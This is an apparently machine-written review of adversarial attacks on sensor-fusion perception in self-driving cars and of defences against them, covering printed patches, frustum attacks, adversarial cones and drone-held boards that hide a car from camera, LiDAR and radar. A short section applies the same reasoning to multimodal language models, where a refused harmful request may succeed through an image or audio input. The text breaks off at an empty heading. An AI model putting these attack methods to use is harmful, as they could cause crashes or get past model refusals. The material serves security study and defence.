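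The LiDAR did make phantom attacks harder. They required more than four times as much distortion per pixel as hiding attacks. Park and colleagues also assumed that the system would discard any candidate object at a location with no LiDAR data, but the phantom attacks still succeeded. This rule is a very weak cross-check, since a location can contain LiDAR points without containing a car.

A single patch designed to hide any vehicle it was added to worked 64% of the time. A patch of random noise in the same place never worked, so the attack did not succeed merely by covering part of the car.

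Several defences reduced the success of these attacks without stopping them. Training on images with added fog, snow and other distortions left the success rate for hiding vehicles at 92%. Adversarial training reduced it to 63%, and the success of phantom attacks to 51%, but also made the detector less accurate on ordinary scenes. (Yang and colleagues proposed a defence specifically against attacks on one source in the same year.)

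All of these attacks altered image files directly and relied on full access to the detector. They also targeted only one detector, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.

### A printed patch and an accurate LiDAR

Cheng and colleagues tested a more realistic attack on six newer camera-LiDAR detectors. Using nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, they simulated how a printed pattern would appear to the car's camera and left the LiDAR data unchanged. The attackers again had full knowledge of each detector.

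In the first experiment, the researchers placed the pattern on the road in front of a stationary car to hide objects around it. They designed the pattern using one half of a recorded scene and tested it on the other half, which could contain different objects.

| Detector | Mean average precision without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 |
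| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 |

The fall from 0.824 to 0.353 comes from BEVFusion-PKU alone, though the paper's summary presents it as a general result of the attack. Its score for pedestrians dropped from 0.990 to 0.242. Four of the six detectors were practically unaffected. The paper's first version, from April 2023, covered five fusion detectors and also reports the fall to 0.353.

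The difference seems to come mainly from how the detectors process the image before fusion. The two vulnerable detectors use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image, so a pattern on the road can affect how the detector represents a pedestrian several metres away. DeepInteraction, UVTR and TransFusion use a convolutional network, which mostly combines neighbouring pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on the objects.

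In the second experiment, the researchers covered about a ninth of a vehicle's rear with a pattern. This worked on all six detectors. The target's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 threshold for counting an object as detected. Detection of other objects hardly changed, so anyone monitoring the detector's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

A camera-only detector's score for the target fell by 90%, from 0.955 to 0.095, while the fusion detectors' scores fell by an average of 79%. The LiDAR therefore made some difference, but even the most resistant fusion detector, BEVFusion-MIT, ended at 0.219, which still counts as a miss.

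These results also show that a sensor's contribution to accuracy is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. The camera adds 0.03 to BEVFusion-PKU's published accuracy, but in the first experiment a false camera image lowered accuracy by 0.47. The gap is very large, though the ratio means little because the two figures come from different test data.

In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three people on a closed road, with and without a printed pattern on the ground. They put these photographs into 30 recorded frames whose LiDAR data showed people in similar positions. The average detection score fell from 0.672 without the pattern to 0.217 with it. The test included the effects of real printing, light and camera optics, but no car drove towards the pattern and no LiDAR scanned the photographed scene.

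Distance limits the attack. In another simulated test, a pattern on the road cut BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy by 59% to 71% at distances of seven to nine metres but had almost no effect at ten metres, perhaps because the pattern covered too few pixels at that distance. A car moving at speed would be within range only very briefly.

In the cost model, the attacker now has to manipulate only one channel and no longer needs to match it to the others. Developing the attack took about 15 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and each further use mainly requires printing and placing the pattern. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks on LiDAR data, which needed laser equipment or industrial 3D printers.

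### Attacking only the LiDAR

An attacker who does have laser equipment can attack only the LiDAR. Producing a separate result from each sensor offers little protection if one sensor's result usually prevails. Cheng and colleagues mention that Hallyburton and colleagues succeeded in 2022 with a black-box attack on the LiDAR of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses this approach, called late fusion. They suggest that the attack worked because Apollo gives more weight to the LiDAR's results.

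The attack by Hallyburton and colleagues is called a frustum attack. A frustum is the pyramid-shaped region of space behind a box in a camera image. Anything inside it appears in roughly the same part of the picture, whether near or far away. If a real car is 20 metres ahead, an attacker can place false LiDAR points in front of it, in the same direction. The camera image then supports the presence of a car in that direction and contains no direct measurement that contradicts the false distance.

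The usual test for matching the sensors may not catch false points that put a car at the wrong distance. Suppose the real car is 20 metres away and the false points look like a car of the same size at 15 metres. The false car's box in the image would be a third taller and wider than the real car's box. The smaller box fits inside the larger one, so the overlap is (15/20)² = 0.56, enough to pass at a threshold of either 0.4 or 0.5. The system may then place the car five metres too close and brake for it.

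This is a problem even for a strict "all" rule. Both sensors confirm that there is a car in that direction, but only one measures its distance. An agreement rule protects only the parts of a claim that more than one channel can check. A radar could help because it measures distance independently.

### Cameras and radar

Whether a system with radar benefits from this depends on how it uses the radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five camera-radar networks on nuScenes, two that detect objects and three that estimate the distance to each point in the image. Each attack targeted one sensor and left the other unchanged.

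The attacks required no knowledge of the networks. They degraded the camera image in eight ways, including ordinary blur, the motion blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, and distortion from an extra lens. In the radar data, they falsified distances, added false points or removed real ones.

The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with the strongest falsification of radar distances, a 200% change. It gives percentage changes because some networks had different starting scores in the camera and radar tests.

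| Network | What it measures | Camera attacked | Radar attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection accuracy | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection accuracy | −25% | −8% |
| Cam&mmWave | Average distance error | +412% | +13% |
| DORN | Average distance error | +333% | +17% |

RC-PDA, the fifth network, shows the same pattern. Mild attacks on the camera were often enough. The weakest of the three levels of motion blur raised the distance error of Cam&mmWave by 251%, but removing 70% of the radar points lowered RADIANT's detection accuracy only from 0.380 to 0.370.

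Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these networks use radar. A camera image is dense, while a radar produces relatively few points, so the networks base most of their output on the image. The object detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The networks also give little weight to radar points that seem unreliable.

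So these networks have a kind of one-way consistency check. They discard radar points that don't fit the camera image, but they don't check the image against the radar. False radar points therefore do little harm, but accurate ones that contradict a false image may also have little effect. If a network performs almost as well after losing 70% of its radar data, the radar probably isn't much of a safeguard against false camera images.

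Zhou and colleagues excluded attacks on both sensors at once, so their results do not show how the networks would respond to forged data that agreed across both. They also aimed only to reduce overall performance and did not try to hide or fake a chosen object. They did not optimise the radar attacks against each network, so a more carefully designed attack might do more damage.

Most of the camera-LiDAR detectors relied more on the LiDAR, but attackers fooled them through the camera. The camera-radar networks rely more on the camera, and attackers fooled them through the camera too. Knowing which sensor a network prefers is therefore not enough to predict where it is weakest, so developers have to attack each channel separately and measure the result.

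### When fusion does help

A second channel can still help against attacks on the first. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied camera-LiDAR networks that locate objects in the image, and found that fusion was usually both more accurate and more robust against attacks on one source than a network with a single sensor.

In a digit-recognition study, Nakano and colleagues compared networks that fuse image and sound with networks that receive only one of the two. The smallest attack they tried reduced the sound-only network's accuracy to about 60%. The fused networks withstood attacks on one channel better than the corresponding single-input networks did, whichever channel was attacked and whether fusion took place early, midway or late.

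Attacking both channels changed the result. The fused networks then lost more accuracy than the image-only network did under an attack on its image. Adding sound had made the system easier to attack for anyone who could alter both inputs.

Both results can be true. A second channel reduces the influence of the first, which helps if the attacker can reach only the first channel. But an attacker who can reach both has more inputs to change, and the added ones may be easier to manipulate than the originals.

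Suppose, with invented numbers, that each network starts with a margin of 10 in favour of the correct answer and makes a mistake when the margin drops below zero. An attack on the image-only network reduces its margin by 8, and an attack on the sound-only network reduces its by 18. The fused network gives each channel half the weight, which halves the effect of each attack.

| Network | Image attacked | Sound attacked | Both attacked |
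|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 2 | – | – |
| Sound only | – | −8 | – |
| Fused | 6 | 1 | −3 |

The fused network withstands an attack on either channel alone, and in both cases it does better than the corresponding single-input network. But it fails when the attacker alters both channels, whereas the image-only network would have withstood an attack on its only input.

Nakano and colleagues report a real weakest-channel effect, but their claim that a fused network is only as robust as its weakest modality is too strong for their results. Even when they attacked both channels, all the fused networks stayed above 60% accuracy until the attack was about four times as large as the one that reduced the sound-only network to 60%. In their experiment, as in the invented example, the fused networks were more robust than the weaker channel alone but less robust than the stronger one.

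Adding a weak channel never makes a claim easier to fake under a strict "all" rule, but it can in a blend, because some of the strong channel's influence shifts to the weak one.

It isn't clear which stage of fusion best resists single-channel attacks. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust than late fusion, but the two performed similarly after adversarial training. Nakano and colleagues found that late fusion seemed to resist attacks on the image best, while intermediate fusion did best against the stronger attack on the sound. They used small networks and simple data, and they call their case studies anecdotal.

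Some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because researchers asked different questions. Yu et al. and Park et al. showed that an attack on one channel can defeat a fusion network. Wang et al. found that the same attack would usually do more harm to a network without the second channel. A developer deciding whether to add a sensor needs Wang et al.'s kind of comparison, with the same attack and comparable networks. *Unity is Strength?* (2024), a benchmark for object detectors, is designed for this comparison. It covers seven fusion models and five single-sensor models, with six types of attack on the camera and five on the LiDAR, all based on physical attacks on sensors.

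The evidence is mixed enough to justify NIST's caution about multimodal models, and a developer can't cite the number of modalities as evidence of robustness.

### Language models with several kinds of input

Many language models are now multimodal, accepting images and sound as well as text, but these inputs usually serve a different purpose from the sensors on a car. A car's camera, LiDAR and radar all measure the same road, so each can in principle confirm or contradict the others. A person using a chat assistant can type a question, upload a photograph of it or say it aloud, and the assistant will respond to any one of these without checking it against another.

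An attacker who wants a harmful answer needs only one input type to work, which is equivalent to an "any" rule. Suppose a model wrongly answers a certain harmful request in 1% of attempts by text, 3% by image and 5% by sound (again invented figures). An attacker who knows this will use sound. One who tries each input once, with independent results, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 9%. A single attempt on a text-only version of the same model would succeed 1% of the time.

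Adding an input type can therefore weaken such a system even if it works well for ordinary users. A model that refuses typed requests may not refuse the same requests in a picture or a recording, so developers have to test input types both separately and in combination.

As in the caller service, one person normally controls all the inputs. Even if a chat assistant required typed and spoken versions of every request to match, an attacker could provide both.

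A multimodal language model could instead help check other systems, for instance by judging whether a car's camera image and radar data make sense together. Zhou and colleagues mention this as a possibility for future research, but say developers would first have to establish how well calibrated and how fast such a model is, and how it behaves when an attacker has manipulated its sensor data.

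## Attacking every channel with one coordinated deception

Most of the attacks described so far succeeded because a fusion network let one forged channel outweigh the accurate ones. A stricter system prevents this. If a car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who wants to hide the obstacle has to deceive every sensor at once. Two research groups have built such a joint attack using physical objects.

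### Why one object is easier to align than several signals

The attacker could try to run a separate attack on each sensor. For a car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* that the attacker would need stickers on the vehicle they want to hide, several drones hovering at exact positions to mislead the LiDAR, and a device that transmits to the radar. Each attack works only for a limited time, and all three must overlap long enough to have an effect.

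Radar is the hardest sensor to include in a coordinated attack. Some published attacks require the attacker's transmitter to keep time with the victim's radar to within a billionth of a second, and others work only from a fixed angle and distance. In experiments, researchers connected the two devices with a cable or kept both still, which an attacker can't do with a stranger's moving car. Zhu and colleagues call synchronising all three attacks for long enough "almost mission impossible".

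An attacker who uses a physical object avoids most of this work. The light, laser reflections and radio echoes that reach the sensors all come from the same place. As the car approaches, the object grows in the camera image while its measured distance shrinks, and the two changes match because the car's motion causes both. The attacker doesn't need to know when each sensor takes its readings.

The sensors all measure the same scene in different ways. An attacker who can put something into that scene can influence all of them, even if no single false signal would work on more than one.

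Hiding attacks also spare the attacker from keeping a false distance, speed or label consistent across sensors, because sensors that all report nothing automatically agree.

### One shape for the camera and the LiDAR

According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and colleagues presented the first physical attack that fools a camera and a LiDAR together. They aimed to make a self-driving car fail to detect an obstacle in its lane and hit it. They started with a digital model of a common object, such as a traffic cone, and altered its shape slightly until neither sensor's network detected it. A dent changes both the cone's appearance in the camera image and the positions of the LiDAR points on its surface.

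In simplified form, they solved this problem:

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,C(t(g)) + L(t(g))\,\big] + \lambda R(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|g-g_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The normal shape is g₀ and the altered shape is g. C and L are the confidence with which the camera and LiDAR networks, respectively, report the object. Each t is a random shift or rotation, and E averages over many of them so that the shape works from more than one position. R penalises rough surfaces, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and ε limits how far any point may move along each axis.

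Both confidences depend on the same g. The software calculates the false image and the false LiDAR points from one shape and the known positions of the sensors on the car, so the attacker never has to adjust the image to fit the points.

This is a white-box attack, and the attacker has recorded the chosen road with a camera and a LiDAR beforehand. Cao and colleagues attacked networks from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. They paired each of two LiDAR networks with each of two camera networks, which gave four combinations. Both driving systems combine the sensors' separate results with hand-written rules.

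An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so a success would defeat any rule for combining the two results.

| Test | Sensors | Altered object missed | Normal object detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded street scenes, object added digitally | Camera and LiDAR | 91–100% of scenes | 100% of scenes |
| Real car, full-size cube | LiDAR only | 107 of 108 frames | 84 of 99 frames |
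| Miniature road in a laboratory | Camera and LiDAR | 18 of 20 positions | 19 of 20 positions |

In the recorded scenes, the networks missed the cone and a bench every time, and a child's toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. The attack moved no point on an object's surface more than 2 centimetres along any axis. With a limit of half a centimetre, the attack on the cone still worked in 76% of scenes. Cao and colleagues showed pictures to 105 people, who generally thought the altered cone looked as harmless as a normal one.

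In most of these tests, the object stood 7 metres ahead of the car, the reported braking distance at 25 miles per hour. In a separate test at 5 to 35 metres, averaging over random positions during the search raised the success rate from about 80% to over 95%.

The attack relied on gradients. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which improves shapes by trial and error using the networks' scores, hid it in 9% after trying twice as many shapes. An attacker who could query the networks but not compute gradients would probably have needed a much better search method than this genetic algorithm.

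Such an attacker might instead design the object on one system and use it against another. Toy cars designed to fool one combination of networks fooled the others about 75% of the time. But most pairs of combinations share a camera or LiDAR network, so the object often had to fool only one network it wasn't designed for. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about attacks on a car whose networks are both unknown.

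The physical evidence is more limited than the digital results. Cao and colleagues lost access to their test car during the project, so their only full-size test used LiDAR alone, with an older network and a cube instead of a cone. The laboratory test used both sensors, but the camera was a phone's and the cone was about a seventh of its normal size. The test distances were equivalent to only 3 to 3.5 metres from a real car.

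In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The missed detections can therefore lead to a crash, at least on one simulated single-lane road.

Cao and colleagues don't state what the attack costs. They call 3D printing convenient, but they used a miniature because printing a one-metre cone requires an industrial printer, which a university laboratory could not afford.

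The systems that Cao and colleagues attacked did not use radar to confirm obstacles. They acknowledge that a car may have a separate emergency brake with radar or ultrasonic sensors, but argue that the car could still crash because such brakes are unreliable. They cite a study in which the brakes in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. This failure rate is a reason not to rely on the brake, but it isn't evidence that the cone would deceive a radar.

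A radar can stop an attack designed for a camera and LiDAR. Zhu and colleagues simulated an earlier attack that places an object on a car's roof. The camera detected the car in 1% of scenes and the LiDAR in 51%, but the radar detected it in all of them. The attack never succeeded because the system needed only one sensor to detect the car.

### A car hidden from three sensors

Zhu and colleagues then designed an object that also works against radar. A radar detects an object only if its echo is stronger than a threshold, which the system sets according to the background noise. The attacker therefore only has to weaken a car's echo below that threshold. A smooth reflecting board between the radar and the car can do this by deflecting enough of the radio waves, much as a tilted mirror deflects light. The manufacturer can't simply lower the threshold, because its cars would then brake for weak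 echoes from trees and lamp posts.

The same board carries a coloured pattern that misleads the camera, and its laser reflections disturb the pattern of points the LiDAR receives from the car. Zhu and colleagues varied each property of the boards and measured the effect on each sensor. The figures are changes in the sensor's detection confidence, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Property varied | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
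|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Size | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Angle | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Colour pattern | None | High (not measured) | None |

Location strongly affects all three sensors, while the angle mainly affects the radar and the colours affect only the camera. An attacker can therefore choose locations that work against all three sensors, then adjust the angle against the radar and the colours against the camera without undoing the attack on the others.

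This complicates the case for orthogonal channels. Fooling the camera doesn't help the attacker fool the radar, which is what the defender wants, but it doesn't make fooling the radar harder either. The attacker has more work to do but can do it in separate steps. A joint attack would be harder if every change that helped against one sensor made another sensor more likely to detect the car.

For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues fitted a real car with a LiDAR, a camera and a radar and drove it towards a parked black saloon, from 30 metres away to 5 metres away. Near the saloon, two recreational drones held two boards with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre. The attackers knew the networks and chose the place and the target. They didn't need the victim's sensor data, because they prepared the boards with simulated data and recordings from similar sensors.

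Without the boards, each sensor detected the saloon in at least 97% of 343 frames. With them, over 351 frames in two places, the LiDAR detected it in 4%, the camera in 7% and the radar in none. At least one sensor detected it in 10% of frames, so the attack succeeded in 90%. Most of the failures happened close to the saloon:

| Distance | LiDAR detects the car | Camera detects it | Radar detects it | At least one detects it |
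|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 5–10 m | 9% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

When an attacker can deceive each sensor almost every time, making the sensors' failures more independent gains the defender almost nothing. The attack deceived the LiDAR in 96% of frames, the camera in 93% and the radar in 100%. If these successes had been independent, all three sensors would have missed the saloon together in about 89% of frames. No form of dependence could have brought that below 89%, since 0.96 + 0.93 + 1.00 − 2 = 0.89.

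The second sensor did help at close range. Between 5 and 10 metres, the camera alone would have detected the saloon in 16% of frames, while the combined system detected it in 24%.

Whether those few detections could prevent a crash depends on the software that receives them. When Zhu and colleagues passed the results to Apollo's planning software, the simulated car stopped 8 metres short of the saloon without the boards but hit it in both places with them. Driving systems usually ignore an object until they have detected it several times within a short period, because otherwise they would brake for every false alarm. This filter helped the attacker. Cao and colleagues put the braking distance from 25 miles per hour at 7 metres, so a slow car that acted on its first detection at 10 metres might still have stopped.

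The success rate stayed at about 90% even when the boards were 15 centimetres out of place or tilted 12 degrees too far, and the drones' normal errors were smaller than that. A passing vehicle or an approach from slightly to one side made little difference. Results were similar at speeds from 5 to 20 miles per hour, but Zhu and colleagues report no runs above 20.

The attack also worked without drones in another test, where the researchers disguised the boards as advertising on the target car. The LiDAR detected the car in 6% of 138 frames, the camera in 1% and the radar in none, so all three missed it at the same time in at least about 93% of frames. This version requires the attacker to have access to the target car.

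Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar data, calculating new boards for each scene. The attack succeeded in 94% of them, using between two and three boards on average. When they placed the boards at random and optimised everything else, it succeeded in 1%. They also retrained the networks to depend less on the vulnerable locations, which cut the success rate to 50%.

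Zhu and colleagues also attacked six other fusion systems that combined the sensors in several ways. Each had detected every target before the attack, and none detected more than 10% afterwards. But they designed new boards for each system, so the results show that the method works on different designs when the attacker knows them, not that boards made for one system would fool another.

They describe the boards as cheap and easy to make but don't give a total cost. They mention a professional drone and positioning station that cost $17,300, but say recreational drones are accurate enough. The materials are probably a small expense for the attacker compared with finding out which networks a commercial car uses.

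### Few studies attack several sensors together

Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025. Seven attack systems that combine sensors, and only four attack several sensors in coordination. The four include the studies by Cao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, and another on the car's estimate of its own position rather than its detection of obstacles. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and even fewer cover varied weather and light.

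Khan and colleagues give four reasons for the gaps:

- Joint attacks are harder to test. Researchers have to synchronise several attacks, which may require expensive hardware or access to a commercial car whose fusion software is secret.
- Many researchers assume that fusion is secure because it is redundant. They demonstrate an attack on one sensor, then recommend adding others without checking that this would stop it.
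- Current driving simulators can't model many of these attacks realistically, while real tests require a closed track, a safety driver and a car full of instruments.
- The work combines signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and most research groups specialise in only one or two of them.

The loss of Cao and colleagues' test car fits this account. But some of these obstacles apply only to research. A criminal doesn't need a closed track, a safety driver or results that hold up in peer review, and may be satisfied with one success at a carefully chosen place. The small number of studies is therefore weak evidence that joint attacks are hard to carry out, and better evidence that nobody knows how often they would work across different cars, roads and weather.

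### A phantom pedestrian made in data

Khan and colleagues also propose a joint attack that would make a car detect a pedestrian who isn't there, unlike the attacks by Cao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, which hid real objects. The attacker would use invisible light to create a false figure in the camera image and a second signal to create matching LiDAR points. The attacker would need a clear line of sight from roughly 10 to 100 metres away and would have to know approximately where the sensors are on the car, but wouldn't need access to the network's parameters.

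The alignment problem returns because this attack uses two signals. Khan and colleagues assume that the false image and the false points must appear within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, since the car keeps moving. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds and 70 centimetres in 50. An error of 70 centimetres is wider than most pedestrians, so it could put the image and the points in noticeably different places.

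Khan and colleagues took a street scene from a public dataset, pasted a picture of a real pedestrian into the image and added artificial points to the LiDAR data at the corresponding place. They did not build any of the equipment. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. It also detected a real car in the scene with a confidence of 0.43, and they attribute this lower figure to the car's distance.

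This shows little more than that a detector can accept well-made false data. Khan and colleagues show one example and report no success rate. A single program placed both the picture and the points, so they were perfectly aligned, and the simulation didn't test the hardest part of the attack, which is aligning them. It also left out how light weakens over distance, the filters in car cameras and the precise timing that false LiDAR points require. Khan and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and don't claim that the attack would work under all real conditions.

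A more basic doubt is whether the detector used the camera image at all. Khan and colleagues call it a fusion model, but it is PointPillars, which their own background section lists as a network for LiDAR data. Zhu and colleagues also use PointPillars as their LiDAR network. If Khan and colleagues ran the standard version, the pasted picture had no effect and the experiment attacked only one sensor. Adding only the picture or only the points would have tested this, but they report no such comparison. The experiment therefore can't show that agreement between the two forgeries made the car accept the phantom.

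### What a joint attack costs compared with a single-sensor attack

The closest single-sensor comparison is the printed pattern Cheng and colleagues used against the camera in camera-LiDAR systems. The table lists it beside the two ways of attacking several sensors.

| | Printed pattern, camera only | One type of object, several sensors | Separate signals, several sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A printer | Printed objects or boards, sometimes drones | Separate equipment for each sensor |
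| Knowledge | The whole detector | The networks for every sensor | The sensors' positions and at least part of the design |
| Access | A spot on the road or on a vehicle | A chosen place or vehicle, with recordings or simulations of it | A clear line of sight to the moving car |
| Timing | None | None between sensors, though drones must be in place | 10–50 ms assumed for camera and LiDAR, far less for some radar attacks |
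| Reusability | Worked on later frames of the same scene | Partial transfer between networks in one study, new designs for new scenes | Equipment reusable, aiming and timing repeated each time |

If a physical object can deceive all the sensors, attacking several instead of one adds least to the attacker's equipment and timing requirements. The boards in Zhu and colleagues' experiment needed only coarse positioning, and the drones had to hover for less than three seconds at a vehicle speed of 20 miles per hour. In the cost model, using an object removes most of the extra effort of making the forgeries match.

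Knowing the target networks is a larger burden for the attacker. Attackers in all the object experiments had this knowledge, and a joint attack requires it for each sensor. Cheng and colleagues' single-sensor attack also relied on it, so a manufacturer can't count secrecy as an advantage of using several sensors. But when the networks are unknown, each additional one gives an attack designed on other networks another chance to fail.

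Reuse is limited too. Cao and colleagues appear to have optimised a separate shape for each recorded scene, so their 100% success rate doesn't mean that one cone worked in every scene. An attacker can use their released code to calculate a shape for a new road without developing the method again, but must still record each new location, then print the object and place it there. That work may matter little to someone planning one staged accident, but it is a serious burden for anyone who wants to attack many cars in many places.

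Joint attacks have been easiest when the attacker wants to hide something, knows the system and can choose the place. Making all the sensors report an obstacle on an empty road is harder. A physical object can't easily do this, because anything solid enough to reflect light, laser pulses and radio waves is really there, and a car that brakes for it has made at most a partial mistake. The attacker has to go back to using separate signals and aligning them.

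Zhu and colleagues defeated an "any" rule on the road by hiding a real car from every sensor. None of these three studies defeated an "all" rule by faking an obstacle for every sensor with real signals. An "all" rule may therefore protect well against phantoms, though it remains weak against hiding attacks.

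## Training and checking for consistency between channels

Fusion networks don't require their channels to agree unless developers build that in. Developers can write a check that compares the results from each sensor, or train the network on attacks so that it learns to discount a channel that conflicts with the others. How well either works depends heavily on how many channels the attacker can alter and whether the attacker knows about the defence.

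### Comparing boxes in the camera image

The usual hand-written check in late fusion is the overlap test between the camera's box and the LiDAR's. The LiDAR's box is three-dimensional, so the software first has to work out where it would appear in the image. It converts each corner of the box into coordinates relative to the camera, then projects it:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + u_0, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + v_0$$

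X and Y are the corner's horizontal and vertical distances from the camera's line of sight, Z is its distance ahead, f is the focal length in pixels, and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. The software draws the smallest rectangle around the projected corners and scores its overlap with the camera's box as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the LiDAR detects the back of a car 20 metres ahead, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall. The LiDAR's box measures 90 by 75 pixels in the image. The camera's box is the same size but 10 pixels further to the right, because one sensor has turned by about half a degree since calibration. The boxes share 80 × 75 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 7,500, so they score 0.8 and pass a threshold of 0.5.

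The same misalignment matters much more for a half-metre-wide pedestrian 40 metres away. The pedestrian's box is only 12.5 pixels wide, so a shift of 10 pixels leaves an overlap of 2.5 pixels and a score of 2.5/22.5, or 0.11. The check then treats one pedestrian as two conflicting objects, even without an attack.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would fix this but give an attacker more room for error. At 0.5, false LiDAR points shaped like the car can be up to 0.6 metres to one side of the car the camera detects and still match it. At 0.1, they can be almost 1.5 metres away.

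Developers also have to decide what to do with a box that has no match. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which used mirrors to mislead a LiDAR, proposes a monitor that would flag these cases. A mirror can create a phantom that only the LiDAR detects, or hide a real object from the LiDAR alone, so the sensors disagree. But the paper warns that a simple version of the monitor could cause dangerous false alarms. A reflective road sign, for example, may be very visible to a camera but produce few LiDAR points.

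They also tried adding a thermal camera, which measured only the background temperature where the phantom seemed to be. The monitor is only a proposal, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. No overlap check can help if an attacker hides an object from every sensor, as Zhu and colleagues did with their boards, because there are no boxes to compare.

### Training a network to find the odd one out

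A fusion network can also learn to detect conflicts before its channels produce any boxes. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues add two parts to an ordinary fusion network with at least three input channels.

The first is an "odd-one-out" network. Each channel already has its own feature extractor, which turns the raw input xᵢ into features zᵢ. The odd-one-out network takes the features from all k channels and outputs k + 1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that an attacker has altered channel 1, channel 2 and so on, and the last is the probability that all the channels are clean.

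The second part is a new fusion layer with k + 1 ways of combining the features. One combination, e₁, leaves out channel 1, another leaves out channel 2, and so on, while the last uses everything. The layer adds up their results, weighted by the odd-one-out network's probabilities:

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

Training works like this:

1. The software passes a clean example through the network and labels it "nothing altered".
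2. For each channel in turn, it computes an adversarial input against the whole defended network and labels that channel as the altered one.
3. It updates the two new parts so that they both identify the altered channel and give the right final answer. The original feature extractors stay as they were.

Suppose the odd-one-out network gives a 90% probability that someone has altered a car's camera image. The combination without the camera then receives 90% of the weight, and the combinations that include it receive the other 10%. This reduces the camera's influence but doesn't remove it, so an attacker who can push the camera's features far outside their normal range might still do some damage. Training on attacks against the whole network should make this harder.

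Yang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects in street scenes, and judging whether a film review is positive or negative. They attacked one channel at a time, using adaptive attacks made with full knowledge of the defended network. The table shows accuracy for actions and reviews, and average precision for cars, all in percent. The last column gives the result for a network that never receives the attacked channel, which is roughly the best this kind of defence can achieve.

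| Task | Channel attacked | No defence | Best earlier defence | Odd-one-out | Channel left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Picture | 0.0 | 6.6 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Actions | Motion | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Actions | Sound | 0.0 | 8.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars | Camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars | LiDAR | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
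| Reviews | Sound | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Reviews | Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Reviews | Text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Without attacks, the undefended networks scored 30.2, 93.5 and 79.8 respectively. In the first two tasks, two accurate channels therefore gave the networks almost no protection against a false third.

Yang and colleagues report gains over the best earlier defence of 7.8–25.2 percentage points in action recognition, 19.7–48.2 in object detection and 1.6–6.7 in judging reviews. The 48.2-point gain is for detecting cars when the stereo depth is false, where their defence scores 89.8 and the best earlier one 41.6. The 1.6-point gain doesn't appear in the main results, where the smallest gain for reviews under attack is 2.55 points.

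The defence has little effect on accuracy with ordinary data. Average precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6, while accuracy in the other two tasks rose slightly. Training the defence takes fairly little compute for object detection, where the new parts contain only about 3% of the network's parameters, compared with about 65% in action recognition.

The odd-one-out network identifies the attacked channel more often when the channels have more in common. In the street scenes, all three channels contain information about the same objects, and the network was right at least 93% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where the sound may reveal little about the picture, it was right in only 73% to 89% of attacks. It also wrongly flagged a channel in about a third of the unaltered kitchen clips.

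Yang and colleagues also tried comparing the channels' final answers, such as the coordinates of their boxes, which is closer to the overlap check. This generally worked less well than comparing features, probably because features contain context that a box or a label leaves out. When the attacker altered the camera image of a street scene, for example, the detection rate was 86.8% using final answers and 93.5% using features.

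The street-scene results may overstate how well the defence would work against real attacks. The third channel is a depth map calculated from a pair of camera images. Yang and colleagues altered the finished map and the camera image separately, whereas a pattern in the real scene could affect both.

### When two of three channels are false

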